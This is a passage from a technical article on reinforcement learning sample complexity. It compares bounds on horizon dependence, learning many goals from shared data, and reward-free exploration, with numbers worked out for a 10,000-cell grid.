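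On the algorithms' side, the number of states was harder to get right than the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter had come close in 2012 for a discounted agent that learns from one unbroken run. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, they proved that an optimistic algorithm makes at most about

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

mistakes by Kakade's count (time steps at which the policy is more than ε short of the best). This has the same form as the bound for a simulator, but the proof requires that every action has at most two possible next states and that the agent knows which two. Without this condition, their bound grows by another factor of S.

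A move in the grid can end in any of five cells, so it breaks the condition. Lattimore and Hutter handle the general case by replacing each action with a tree of two-way branches, which can add as many as 2S states for every state-action pair. Five outcomes need only a few extra states per pair, so the penalty for the grid should be much smaller than a factor of 10,000.

They also proved a lower bound with the same cubic dependence on 1/(1−γ), which holds for every algorithm. In their hard MDP, an agent choosing between actions of nearly equal value makes on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε²) wrong choices per action. Before each choice, it waits about 1/(1−γ) steps in a state where it can neither do anything wrong nor learn anything. Those steps still count as mistakes if the agent will choose badly when the wait ends. With the grid's numbers, that is 400 wrong choices at 100 steps each, or 40,000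 mistakes per pair. One power of the horizon comes from counting time steps instead of decisions, just as H² in episodes becomes H³ in steps.

Dann and Brunskill adapted this approach to episodes and allowed any number of next states. Their algorithm follows an ε-optimal policy in all but about C·SAH²/ε² episodes, where C is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. C can be as large as S, which would put this bound a factor of S above their lower bound. In the grid C is 5, so the gap is only a factor of five if the agent knows which cells each move can lead to.

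UCBVI removed the factor for small ε because, as with a simulator, it is enough to estimate the average next value rather than each transition probability. But that argument holds only for a fixed set of values, and an exploring agent computes its optimistic values from the same data as its transition estimates. Correcting for this adds a second term of H²S²A/ε episodes to the bound. In the grid, the first term is 16 million episodes and the second is 800 billion. The second stays larger until ε falls below 1/S, which here is a ten-thousandth of a step.

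*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) eliminated this second term for inhomogeneous dynamics. Its bound of SAH³/ε² episodes matches the lower bound, up to logarithms, for every ε up to H. For a problem of the grid's size, earlier algorithms had reached that rate only for tolerances below a hundredth of a step. The new algorithm, a form of Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), is also optimistic, but it recomputes its estimates only when the number of times it has tried some action in some state at some step reaches a power of two. Each estimate then changes only about log₂K times in K episodes. So few sequences of updates are possible that a union bound over all of them doesn't bring back the factor of S.

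The homogeneous case is still open, because pooling data from different steps makes the estimates depend on one another in more complicated ways. For the grid at a tolerance of 5 steps, again without constants and logarithms, the version of MVP that pools its data has a bound of about 8 billion episodes. Treating the grid as inhomogeneous lowers the bound to 1.6 billion, even though this ignores the fact that the grid is time-homogeneous. This is surely a weakness of the proofs and not a reason to throw information away. At a tolerance of one step, Dann and Brunskill's older bound is much better than either, with 2 billion episodes against about 40 billion, because it uses the grid's small C.

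A similar gap remains for agents that learn from one unbroken run and are judged by their average reward. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives a regret bound with an extra factor of S in its second term. The authors conjecture that a better proof could remove this factor, but expect that to be very challenging.

### Which power of the horizon?

Papers report exponents of the horizon H from 0 to 4 for essentially the same cost. Most of the variation comes from whether the cost is measured in episodes or steps, whether the dynamics may change during an episode, and whether ε is a number of steps or a fraction x of the horizon. The grid column below uses H = 100 and a tolerance of 5 steps, so x = 0.05.

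| Dynamics | Unit | Tolerance of ε steps | Tolerance of xH steps | In the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Episodes | SAH²/ε² | SA/x² | 16 million |
| Homogeneous | Steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH/x² | 1.6 billion |
| Inhomogeneous | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH/x² | 1.6 billion |
| Inhomogeneous | Steps | SAH⁴/ε² | SAH²/x² | 160 billion |

An "H³ bound" can therefore mean 1.6 billion steps or 1.6 billion episodes, which is 100 times as many steps. Differences in reward scaling cause even more confusion. When Dann and Brunskill restated a bound from Kakade's thesis, they had to change H³ to H⁶ because Kakade scales rewards differently and the bound contains 1/ε³.

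The choice between ε and x matters most when the horizon changes. Suppose the deadline in the grid rises from 100 steps to 1,000. If the agent may still waste only 5 steps, it needs 1.6 billion episodes instead of 16 million, and 1.6 trillion steps instead of 1.6 billion. The number of steps grows a thousandfold because it scales with the cube of the horizon. If the agent may waste 50 steps, which is still 5% of the deadline, it needs the same 16 million episodes as before. They contain 16 billion steps, ten times as many as with the shorter deadline, so the number of steps grows linearly with the horizon.

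Neither kind of tolerance suits all goals. Wasting 50 steps may be fine on a 900-step trip, but it would make a ten-step trip six times as long. A relative tolerance scales with the deadline rather than the distance to the goal, so an agent that must reach both near and far goals could meet it while performing very badly on the near ones.

Near goals have an advantage, though, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved a bound that shrinks as the expected cost of the best policy, c⋆, gets smaller. With a penalty of 1 per step, c⋆ is the expected travel time. The main term becomes SAH²c⋆/ε², and there is a smaller term of SAH²/ε. For a goal ten steps from the start, the two add up to about 240 million episodes, compared with 1.6 billion in the worst case for inhomogeneous dynamics. The agent doesn't need to know c⋆ in advance.

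### A reward on arrival

With an arrival reward, the total reward is at most 1, however long the episode. Without discounting, a policy's value is therefore its chance of arriving before the deadline, and ε = 0.05 means that chance is at most five percentage points below the best possible. In the homogeneous case, learning takes SA/ε² episodes for small ε, a formula that doesn't contain H. For the grid, that is 16 million episodes whether the deadline is 100 steps or 10,000, although the total number of steps still grows with episode length.

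Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the sample complexity must be at least SAH/ε² even when the total reward is at most 1. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) refuted this with an algorithm whose sample complexity depends on H only through logarithms. The algorithm is far from practical, since its running time is exponential and its sample complexity bound contains S⁵A⁴/ε³.

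Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then introduced the original MVP, which runs in polynomial time and needs about

SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes,

again with only logarithms of H. The first term is also the cost of a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a state, takes one action and receives its reward immediately. So once ε is below about 1/S, planning over many steps through unknown dynamics adds almost nothing to the number of episodes. The agent may need to know more to plan a long route, but a long episode also gives it more transitions to learn from. This depends on being able to pool the data across steps, and with inhomogeneous dynamics the factor of H comes back.

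The bound allows the whole reward to arrive in a single step, which is important for goals. Many earlier bounds assume that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which suits a penalty on every step but excludes a reward on arrival. Scaling the rewards down makes such a bound apply, but Zhang, Ji and Du point out that this multiplies the number of episodes by H², or 10,000 in the grid. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) had already avoided this factor in the main term of its regret bound, though powers of H remained in the smaller terms.

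Other work has removed even the logarithm of H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did so with a sample complexity exponential in the number of states, and *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) reduced the number of episodes to S⁹A³/ε². *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest bound, SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε.

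The logarithm was hard to remove because the best values depend on how many steps remain. The transition estimates have to be accurate for H different sets of values, and a union bound over all of them adds log H. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, when rewards are never negative, a state's best value can only fall as the deadline approaches. If one rounds the values down to multiples of some small width w, each state's value can drop at most 1/w times. All S states together then pass through at most 1 + S/w different sets of rounded values, however large H is. (Simple rounding can inflate the variance, so the actual proof treats values close to the average separately.)

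This answers a theoretical question, but it doesn't help with the grid. The second term of the new bound is about 10³⁵ episodes there, compared with 8 billion for MVP, and the logarithm it removes is only 4.6 for a horizon of 100.

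## Does learning many goals multiply the cost by the number of goals?

Two papers from 2026 answer yes. In May, Wibault and colleagues gave the minimax number of samples for an agent that must be able to reach any of G goals as

SGA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

apart from constants, and in October *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* repeated the formula. With every cell of the grid as a possible goal, it comes to 16 trillion samples, 10,000 times the 1.6 billion for one goal. That many samples are certainly enough, but the best algorithm needs far fewer. If the dynamics are the same for every goal, and the agent knows what counts as reaching each one, a single dataset serves all 10,000 goals. It has to be only about 1.7 times as large as a dataset for one goal.

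### Where the product comes from

Both papers start from Lattimore and Hutter's bound for a single goal, SA/((1−γ)³ε²), and multiply it by G in one step. Neither proves that the factor is necessary. Wibault and colleagues describe the appendix that contains this step as "some intuition" for choosing how to structure a policy. They also multiply the fixed-horizon rate, SAH³/ε², by G, although *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives it as the minimax rate for one task only.

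One argument does multiply the cost by the number of goals. It treats each state-goal pair as a state in a larger MDP. The single-goal bound holds for every MDP, so it applies to this one with S replaced by SG, the number of pairs. Running a single-goal learner from scratch for each goal gives the same total, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, and Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, both call this option naive.

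These arguments prove that the product is a sufficient number of samples. It is the minimax rate only if some goal-reaching problem also needs that many. The lower bound for MDPs with SG states doesn't show this, because it relies on MDPs in which every state-action pair has its own unknown transition probabilities. In the larger MDP built from the grid, the 10,000 copies of a cell all have the same transition probabilities, so an agent that tries moving north from a cell on its way to one goal learns what that move does on the way to every other goal.

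Both papers assume for simplicity that each move always has the same result. Trying every state-action pair once then takes 40,000 samples and gives a planner enough information to compute the shortest route to every cell in the grid. A learner with only one goal could need nearly as many samples.

Both papers later reduce the product by grouping state-goal pairs that require the same behaviour. But goals can share data even when their best actions differ. If two goals lie on opposite sides of a cell, they require opposite moves from that cell, yet the same samples are equally useful for both goals.

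### One dataset for every goal

In the plug-in approach, the learner queries every state-action pair n times, whatever the goal. For each goal g, it then makes two changes that require no data. It sets the reward to 1 at g and 0 everywhere else, which is the step penalty shifted up by 1. It also makes g absorbing, so that an agent that arrives there stays forever:

P_g(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) for every s other than g

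P_g(g | g, a) = 1

In this altered MDP, the gaps between policies are the same as under step penalties. The changed dynamics don't affect the route either, because they apply only after the agent reaches the goal.

The learner makes the same change to its estimates. It overwrites the estimated probabilities for the four moves out of g and keeps those for the other 39,996 pairs. A simulator of the altered MDP would have returned g every time for those four moves, so the altered records have exactly the same distribution as n samples per pair from that simulator. They are therefore a proper dataset for goal g, and any theorem about the plug-in approach with one reward applies to them. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, which covers the tolerance of 5 steps, guarantees a policy that is ε-optimal from every state with probability at least 1−δ′, if n is at least a constant times

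log(SA / ((1−γ)δ′)) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

The learner repeats the planning for each goal, always with the same samples, and so obtains G policies. Together they are one goal-conditioned policy. Each of them may fail with probability δ′, and the learner wants all of them to succeed with probability at least 1−δ. It sets δ′ = δ/G and applies the union bound:

P(at least one goal fails) ≤ G × δ/G = δ

With the sharper logarithm that Zurek and Chen proved, the total number of queries is then a constant times

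SA log(SAG/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

G now appears only inside the logarithm, because the chance that an estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. If the pollster who estimates mean income asks the same people 10,000 questions instead of one, each average is as accurate as before, and a somewhat larger sample makes it unlikely that any of the 10,000 is far off.

Every policy comes from the same data, so the failures aren't independent, but the union bound doesn't require them to be. The learner must still fix the list of goals before it looks at the samples. If the list contains every cell, this isn't a restriction, and a user can pick any goal after inspecting the results.

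### Why one goal already costs nearly as much

A learner that can reach all G goals can reach the hardest one, so it needs at least as many samples as the hardest single-goal problem. The hard MDPs of Azar and colleagues reward an agent for staying in a loop, which is not a goal in the usual sense, but a small change turns them into goal-reaching problems.

Suppose every action in every state has a small chance of taking the agent straight to the goal and otherwise leaves it where it is. With γ = 0.99, a state is worth 49.7 on the shifted scale if that chance is 1% per step, and 55.3 if it is 1.25%. A learner that picks a 1% action when a 1.25% action is available therefore loses more than the permitted 5. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1,600 tries. The general calculation is the same as for the loops, so the learner again needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) tries for each of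 the SA state-action pairs.

The lower bound for one goal and the upper bound for all of them thus differ by constants and a logarithm. When each goal is a single state, there are at most S goals, and log(S²A/δ) is less than twice log(SA/δ). By this proof, the number of samples that guarantees success for all S goals is therefore less than twice the number for one goal, however large S is.

### The grid with 10,000 goals

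With δ = 0.05, the logarithm rises from 13.6 for one goal to ln(40,000 × 10,000/0.05) ≈ 22.8 for 10,000 goals. The table multiplies these logarithms by the 1.6 billion from the single-goal formula and leaves out the constant, which is the same in every entry. In the last column, each goal has its own dataset, and learning must succeed for all the goals together.

| Goals | Logarithm | One shared dataset | Separate datasets |
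|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 22 billion queries | 22 billion queries |
| 100 | 18.2 | 29 billion queries | 2.9 trillion queries |
| 10,000 | 22.8 | 36 billion queries | 365 trillion queries |

Learning all 10,000 goals takes 1.68 times as many samples as learning one. Each doubling of the number of goals adds 0.69 to the logarithm, which adds about 5% of the samples needed for a single goal. The logarithm in the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues also contains the horizon, and using that logarithm gives a ratio of 1.5.

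The learner can also collect only as many samples as one goal needs and accept a slightly weaker guarantee for all goals. The error bound scales with the inverse square root of the number of samples, so 22 billion queries guarantee a loss of at most 5 steps for one goal, or at most 6.5 steps for every goal at once.

This matters for the offline versions of the product formula, in which both papers solve for the error that remains with a dataset of fixed size. The error in the formula grows with the square root of G, so if a dataset gives a tolerance of 5 steps for one goal, the formula gives 500 steps for 10,000 goals. No policy in the grid can lose more than 100 steps, so a bound of 500 guarantees nothing. But if the dataset contains every state-action pair equally often, it is just like one from a simulator, and the true guarantee is again 6.5 steps. Real datasets are rarely that even,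 and both papers include a coverage factor to allow for this, but uneven coverage is a separate problem from the number of goals.

### When the agent has to explore

An exploring agent can't sample every state-action pair equally often. The data it gathers on the way to one goal may also contain little information about parts of the grid that matter for another. So it isn't obvious that the same reduction in samples is possible without a simulator.

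Chen and Zhang proved that it does when the agent knows all the rewards in advance. Their algorithm needs about

SAH³ log M / ε² episodes

for M rewards with time-inhomogeneous dynamics, at every tolerance up to H. Each reward must have the same dynamics, which goals satisfy if the agent is able to wait in any cell. Before each episode, the algorithm uses one shared set of transition counts to compute an optimistic value and a policy for every reward. It then draws one reward at random and follows the policy for it. After a batch of episodes, it runs the same policies again to collect fresh data, from which it computes a cautious estimate for each reward. If the optimistic and cautious estimates for some reward are far apart, the algorithm draws that reward more often in the next batch. The agent thus spends more of its time on the goals about which it is still unsure.

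For the grid's 10,000 goals, log M is 9.2, so the bound is about 15 billion episodes, apart from constants and other logarithms. Learning the goals one by one would take 16 trillion. The factor is 9.2 here and 1.7 with a simulator because log M multiplies the other logarithms in this bound, while log G is added to them in the simulator bound. It is unclear whether an exploring agent needs that many more episodes for single-cell goals, since the matching lower bound uses a different kind of reward.

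In their 2020 paper on task-agnostic exploration, Zhang and colleagues had already found a factor logarithmic in the number of tasks for agents that don't see the rewards while exploring. They use navigation as an example, with one task for each combination of a state and a time step, which makes a million tasks in the grid. An earlier algorithm ran a single-task learner once for each task. Theirs explores once for all of them, and the logarithm of a million is only 13.8. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* considers an agent that must reach every state within L steps of its start. For small ε, its upper and lower bounds are both of order L³SA/ε² exploration steps, again without a factor of G.

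### Goals that are sets of states

The number of goals can be much larger than the number of states if a goal can be a set of states, such as "reach any cell in the north row". The grid has 2^10,000 sets of cells. The same proof covers them all, because the learner can make a whole set absorbing as easily as one cell. But the natural logarithm of 2^10,000 is about 6,931, so the dataset has to be about 510 times as large as for one goal. This increase is no longer negligible, but it is far smaller than the number of goals.

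Some increase of this kind is unavoidable for long lists of arbitrary rewards. Chen and Zhang prove that the hardest list of M rewards increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of at least the smaller of log M and S, up to other logarithms. Wang found the same pattern for agents that have a simulator and must perform well on every weighted mixture of m known rewards. In the hard MDPs of that proof, the agent occasionally leaves for one of d final states, and each reward function gives reward in a different subset of them. Performing well on all mixtures of these 2^d reward functions requires learning the whole distribution over the final states, not just one average. Neither lower bound applies to single-cell goals, so even the factor of 1.7 may be an artefact of the proof.

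Before Wang's result, the bounds for mixtures of m rewards grew linearly with m. One way to get such a bound is to cover all possible weights with a fine net of points and apply a union bound to them. The number of points grows exponentially with m, but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows linearly. Wang removed the linear factor by using the fact that similar mixtures have similar values and need much of the same data.

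In Wang's bound, the factor for the number of goals stops growing at about S, where the dataset is good enough for every possible reward function. The bound is then S²A/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, which is also what the product formula gives for G = S. The formula therefore gives 10,000 single-cell goals the same sample count as the worst case for all reward functions at once.

### When the product is right

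In some real situations, the number of queries does grow in proportion to the number of goals. The simplest is when a rule forbids pooling data. If a warehouse operator trains a separate robot for each customer and may not combine the customers' records, each dataset has to be sufficient by itself, and the total is the 365 trillion queries in the last column of the table.

An algorithm's update rule can impose the same restriction. If Q-learning updates only the entries for the goal it is currently pursuing, it learns nothing about the other 9,999 goals from that experience, so each goal needs its own data. This doesn't apply to all model-free methods. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is model-free, but it stores its transitions and reuses them for each task.

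The number of samples needed is also multiplied by the number of goals if the dynamics change with the goal in unknown ways. Suppose a robot carries a different load to each destination, and the load affects how often it slips. The learner then has SGA unknown distributions to learn instead of SA. In a hard MDP where each action has a separate chance of reaching each goal, as in the lower-bound example above, samples for one load provide no information about another. Only the state-action pairs that the goal affects must be learned separately for each goal. If the load matters in just ten cells, the learner has 40 pairs to learn for each of 10,000 goals and 39,960 to learn once. That makes about 440,000 distributions, eleven times as many as with fully shared dynamics. Making a goal absorbing also changes the dynamics, but it requires no extra samples because the learner knows the change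 in advance.

Rewards can cause a similar problem if the agent doesn't know what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues observe that N unknown reward functions have N×S×A entries, so with enough of them there can be more to learn about the rewards than about the dynamics. In their setting, the learner sees a sampled reward for every task on every recorded transition, and the number of samples needed grows with log N. If each try reveals the reward for only one goal, the learner has to repeat the tries for each goal. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that learning one noisy reward function takes about SA/((1−γ)²ε²) queries, which is 16 million in the grid. For 10,000 goals that makes 160 billion, compared with 1.6 billion for the dynamics, again without logarithms. The number of goals, G, therefore multiplies the queries for rewards but not those for the dynamics. Each goal's reward takes fewer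 queries than the dynamics by a factor of the horizon, so the rewards need more queries in total only when there are more than about 100 goals. With a reliable arrival signal, one try per state-action pair and goal would be enough, or 400 million in all.

Computation grows with the number of goals even when the amount of data needed doesn't. To plan for one goal in the grid, value iteration, the standard method, needs about 1,150 sweeps over the 40,000 pairs to reach the accuracy the theorem requires. With at most five possible next cells per pair, that is about 230 million multiplications, or 2.3 trillion for all 10,000 goals. An ordinary computer can do this in well under an hour. The Q-table also grows with G, but an agent can avoid most of this computation and storage by keeping only the estimated dynamics and planning when it receives a goal. Planning for one goal takes a fraction of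 a second.

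## What if the tasks are revealed only after exploration?

An agent that stores its estimated dynamics can explore before it receives a task, then use those estimates to plan for that task. Theorists study this as a problem with two phases. In the first, the agent runs episodes and records where its actions lead, but sees no rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function and, without collecting more data, has to compute a policy whose expected return from the start state is within ε of the best possible. The sample complexity is the number of episodes in the first phase.

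The number of episodes needed depends on which tasks the agent must be ready for. In reward-agnostic (or task-agnostic) exploration, the task comes from a limited list fixed before the agent collects data. For very small ε, this takes about as many episodes as learning one task, SAH³/ε² with time-inhomogeneous dynamics. In reward-free exploration, the task can be any reward function, and the agent needs S times as many episodes. Single-state goals require only the smaller number, because there are only S of them and they can be listed in advance.

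### Exploring on bonuses alone

UCBZero, the algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' paper on task-agnostic exploration, is optimistic Q-learning without the rewards. It keeps a table Q̄ with an entry for each state, action and step (4 million entries in the grid), and every entry starts at H. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest entry, observes the next state s′ and adds one to t, the number of times it has tried that action in that state at that step. It then updates the entry:

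Q̄_h(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q̄_h(s, a) + α [V̄_{h+1}(s′) + 2b]

V̄_{h+1}(s′) is the highest entry for the next state, capped at H. The weight α = (H+1)/(H+t) equals 1 on the first try, which erases the initial value, and about one half on the hundredth. The bonus b is proportional to √(H³(log N + ι)/t), where N is the number of tasks and ι stands for the other logarithms.

Because no reward enters the update, the table contains only bonuses. An entry is high if the action leads, now or later in the episode, to moves the agent has rarely tried. The agent therefore keeps heading for the parts of the environment it has explored least.

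In the second phase, the algorithm replays the recorded episodes in order, once for each task. It uses the same update but adds the task's reward and halves the total bonus to b. The table gives a slightly different policy at the start of each replayed episode, and the algorithm picks one of these at random as the final policy.

The proof compares the two tables. Without rewards, every policy is worth exactly 0, so each entry in the exploration table is pure overestimate. Zhang and colleagues show that no task's table overestimates the value of its own policy by more than this. Once the average overestimate at the start state has fallen to ε, all N policies are good enough. That takes at most about

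log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

The log N comes from a union bound over the tasks, which makes the bonus slightly larger. With a single task, the bound matches that of the version of the algorithm that receives rewards while exploring.

Other planners can use the recorded data too. Let ρ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches a given state at a given step. After K episodes, UCBZero has tried each action there at least about Kρ²/(H²SA) times. So 16 trillion episodes guarantee about 40,000 tries of each action in a cell that the agent can reach with certainty, but about 400 in one that it can reach only a tenth of the time.

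In the grid, H⁵SA/ε² is also 16 trillion, so UCBZero's bound is no lower than the total for learning the 10,000 cells one by one. The bound's two extra powers of the horizon cancel out the gain from sharing data. With a million tasks, one for each cell and time step, the bound is about 100 times lower than the total for separate learners.

### Noisy rewards and the logarithm

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, every algorithm needs at least about log(N) · H²SA/ε² episodes. In their hard MDP, each action takes the agent to a uniformly random state. The agent knows this, so it only has to learn about the rewards. Most actions give a reward of 1 about half the time, and in each state at each step one action does so slightly more often than the others. The agent must use sampled rewards to find good actions for all N tasks. The more tasks there are, the more likely it is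 that a bad action looks good by chance in at least one of them. Guarding against this multiplies the number of samples by log N, and with infinitely many tasks no amount of data would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this lower bound doesn't carry over to known rewards, so it doesn't apply to goals that are known states.

With known rewards, the number of episodes needed also stops growing once there are enough tasks. If two reward functions are nearly equal everywhere, a good policy for one is nearly as good for the other, so the agent only has to prepare for a finite set of rounded reward functions. A reward function for the grid has HSA = 4 million entries, and the logarithm of the number of rounded functions is a few times that. Replacing log N with this logarithm gives UCBZero a bound of H⁶S²A²/ε² episodes for all reward functions at once, which is far from the best possible.

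### Why preparing for every reward costs a factor of S

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the setting in which the reward function can be anything, even one that an adversary chooses after exploration. Its algorithm first learns policies for reaching each state at each step, by running a single-task learner with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It then collects data by following policies drawn at random from all those it has learned. Once given a reward function, it plans with the dynamics estimated from this data.

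Some states may be almost impossible to reach, so the algorithm ignores any combination of state and step that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such combinations, and acting badly after reaching one loses at most H in reward, so ignoring them all lowers the expected total reward by at most ε/2. The main term of the resulting bound is S²AH⁵/ε² episodes.

Jin and colleagues also proved that the second factor of S is unavoidable. To see why, suppose an action leads to one of 5,000 final states, where the agent stays for about 100 more steps. Half of these states, in an unknown pattern, are 10% more likely than average, and the other half are 10% less likely. Describing the pattern takes nearly 5,000 bits. A reward function can give 1 per step in any chosen set of final states. If that set is the likelier half, the action reaches it 55% of the time, while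 an action with an unrelated pattern reaches it 50% of the time. Over 100 steps, this difference adds up to 5 units of reward. Since the reward function could match any action's pattern, the agent has to know most of the pattern for every action.

If the agent knew the rewarded set in advance, about 400 tries would be enough, as in Dann and Brunskill's example. Learning the whole pattern takes many more. The agent needs about 100 visits to a final state to tell whether it is one of the more likely ones, and 100 visits to each of 5,000 states take 500,000 tries. The number of tries per action is thus proportional to the number of possible next states, which gives one factor of S. The other factor of S comes from a tree of known moves that leads to about S/4 decision states, each with its own hidden patterns. Together they give a lower bound of S²AH²/ε² episodes, which holds even for time-homogeneous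 dynamics if ε is at most a quarter of a step.

A single-state goal reveals almost nothing about such a pattern. If the goal is one of the 5,000 final states, the action reaches it with a probability of either 0.00022 or 0.00018, a difference worth only 0.004 steps. If the agent could move on from those states, a more distant goal would matter more, because some of the 5,000 might be close to it and others far away. The goal would then act like a reward for a whole set of states. But each goal gives only one pattern of values for each number of steps remaining, so the grid's 10,000 goals give at most a million patterns. The 5,000 states have 2^5,000 subsets (about 10^1,505). A union bound over a million patterns adds 13.8 to a logarithm, while one over all the subsets adds about 3,500.

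The grid is also much easier than this worst case. A move can end in at most five cells, so its probabilities can't encode thousands of unknown bits. Preparing for every reward function in the grid should multiply the main term by a factor closer to 5 than to 10,000.

### From the fifth power of the horizon to the third

Before Jin and colleagues' work, R-max, a classic optimistic algorithm, could explore without rewards if all known rewards were set to zero. They calculated that its bound grows with H¹¹, where H is the horizon, and with 1/ε³. Their own algorithm reduced these factors to H⁵ and 1/ε², but it learns to reach each state separately.

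*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) reached H⁴ by dropping the separate learners. The agent computes an upper bound on the error in its value estimates, for any policy and any reward function, and goes where this bound is highest. The bound works much like UCBZero's table, except that S replaces log N because the agent needs the whole next-state distribution. Exploration stops when the bound at the start state falls to ε/2, so the agent can finish early in an easy environment.

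Ménard and colleagues then reduced the exponent of H to 3 in *Fast Active Learning for Pure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, using a bonus that shrinks as 1/n after n tries instead of 1/√n. For time-homogeneous dynamics and a total reward of at most 1, as with a reward on arrival, the algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) needs about S²A/ε² episodes for all reward functions, up to factors logarithmic in H. For the grid with ε = 0.05, that is about 160 billion episodes, whatever the deadline.

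For time-inhomogeneous dynamics, a factor of H separated the best algorithm from the lower bound. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed this gap by raising the lower bound to S²AH³/ε². They add a waiting option to the tree of Jin and colleagues and let the hidden patterns change from step to step. The reward function rewards the agent for waiting until a particular step and then for passing through a particular decision state, so a good policy has to do both. Each episode reveals one outcome from one pattern. For an MDP of the grid's size, the construction has 2,048 decision states and 25 departure times, giving 51,200 combinations, each with a separate pattern for every action. The theorem covers tolerances up to a fifth of a step.

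### One policy that explores for every task

For a limited list of tasks, the agent can avoid the second factor of S. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to reach SAH³/ε² episodes, although only for extremely small ε. Their approach is to find a single exploration policy whose data will serve any task. Let μ_h(s, a) be the probability that this policy takes action a in state s at step h. Ideally, the policy maximizes

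Σ log μ_h(s, a), summed over all states, actions and steps.

The logarithm discourages neglect, since halving the probability of a rare move lowers the sum as much as halving that of a common one. At the maximum, every other policy π satisfies

Σ μ^π_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) ≤ SAH

where μ^π_h(s, a) is the same probability under π. The best policy for a future task therefore can't rely heavily on moves that the exploration policy almost never makes.

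To find this maximum directly, the agent would have to know the dynamics. Li, Yan and colleagues deal with this by working forward through the episode and spending a new batch of episodes on each step. Ridel and Cohen use one continuous run instead. Before each new policy update, their algorithm assigns every combination of state, action and step an artificial reward of

1 / (c + n)

where n is the number of visits so far and c is a constant. It passes these rewards to an online learner, an algorithm designed for rewards that change from one episode to the next. Combinations that the agent has visited often pay less, so the learner gradually shifts toward the others. The exploration policy is the average of all the policies used along the way. Because the rewards over the whole run add up to roughly the slope of the logarithm, this average comes close to the ideal policy.

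The agent then follows the exploration policy for about SAH³/ε² episodes. When it receives a task, it plans with a penalty on uncertain actions rather than the optimism it would use to explore. The penalty keeps it from choosing a route just because a few lucky samples made it look good. Its loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and the exploration policy was designed to ensure that coverage.

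### Lower-order terms at realistic tolerances

Building the exploration policy takes episodes too, so Ridel and Cohen's full bound is

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

apart from constants and logarithms. The second term is called lower-order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. In the grid at a tolerance of 5 steps, however, it is 8 quadrillion episodes, while the first term is 1.6 billion. The first term becomes the larger one only when ε is below 1/(SH), or a millionth of a step.

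Two cautious choices in the proof make the second term so large. Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm ignores a combination of state, action and step only if the exploration policy visits it less than once in 80 million episodes. The constant c is about SH², or 100 million, so the artificial reward for a combination hardly changes until the agent has visited it tens of millions of times. Multiplying 80 million by 100 million gives the 8 quadrillion.

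The table compares the bounds for time-inhomogeneous dynamics. The last column adds both terms for the grid at a tolerance of 5 steps, again without constants and logarithms. Some of the theorems assume that ε is below 1, so their formulas are extended beyond that range here.

| Bound | Tasks | Main term | Lower-order term | Episodes in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBZero | N | SAH⁵/ε² | None | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
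| Li, Yan and colleagues | N | SAH³/ε² | S⁴A⁴H⁷/ε | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Ridel and Cohen | N | SAH³/ε² | S²AH⁴/ε | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Jin and colleagues | All rewards | S²AH⁵/ε² | S⁴AH⁷/ε | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | All rewards | S²AH⁴/ε² | None | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ménard and colleagues | All rewards | S²AH³/ε² | None | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

(Ridel and Cohen list the lower-order term of Li, Yan and colleagues with H⁶, but the conditions in the original theorem give H⁷ once one counts the batches for all H steps.)

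Ridel and Cohen thus improved the total by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. The grid example doesn't support their suggestion that this makes reward-agnostic exploration practical at moderate accuracy. At a tolerance of 5 steps, UCBZero's older bound and the bound of Ménard and colleagues, which covers every reward function, are both 500 times lower than theirs. According to these bounds, an agent with a short list of known tasks would do better to prepare for all possible rewards than to use the algorithm designed for short lists. That order reverses only when the tolerance falls below a hundredth of a step. Since preparing for fewer tasks can't be harder, the large second term probably comes from the algorithm and its proof. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains at low accuracy.

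### Goals are a short list

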